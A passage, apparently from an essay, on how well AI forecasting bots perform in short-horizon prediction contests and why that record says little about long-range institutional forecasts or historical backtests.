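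These contests use questions that resolve within months and leave little room for argument. In the spring round, typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by the middle of March. Forecasters can look up last quarter's figure, and they soon learn whether they were right. A question about a register in 2031 has few comparable cases, and much of the difficulty is deciding what counts. Tying with professionals in these contests is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting institutions years ahead, because nobody has shown that the professionals have that skill.

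Testing AI on history would not easily show whether it can make such forecasts. If a model is asked in what year Chicago's merchants would adopt futures, the answer is already in its training data. A fair test would need a model trained only on texts written before the event.

AI forecasters may help most with the questions that resolve earlier, such as whether a bill will leave committee or how many agents a payment network will register by June. A team of bots can update thousands of these forecasts every week at little cost. A forecaster can use them in the steps above, and the bots' results in the contests give some reason to trust them. The bots have no contest record on estimating the median wait, and changing that number alone moved the registry forecast from 1.6 to 10.2 percent.
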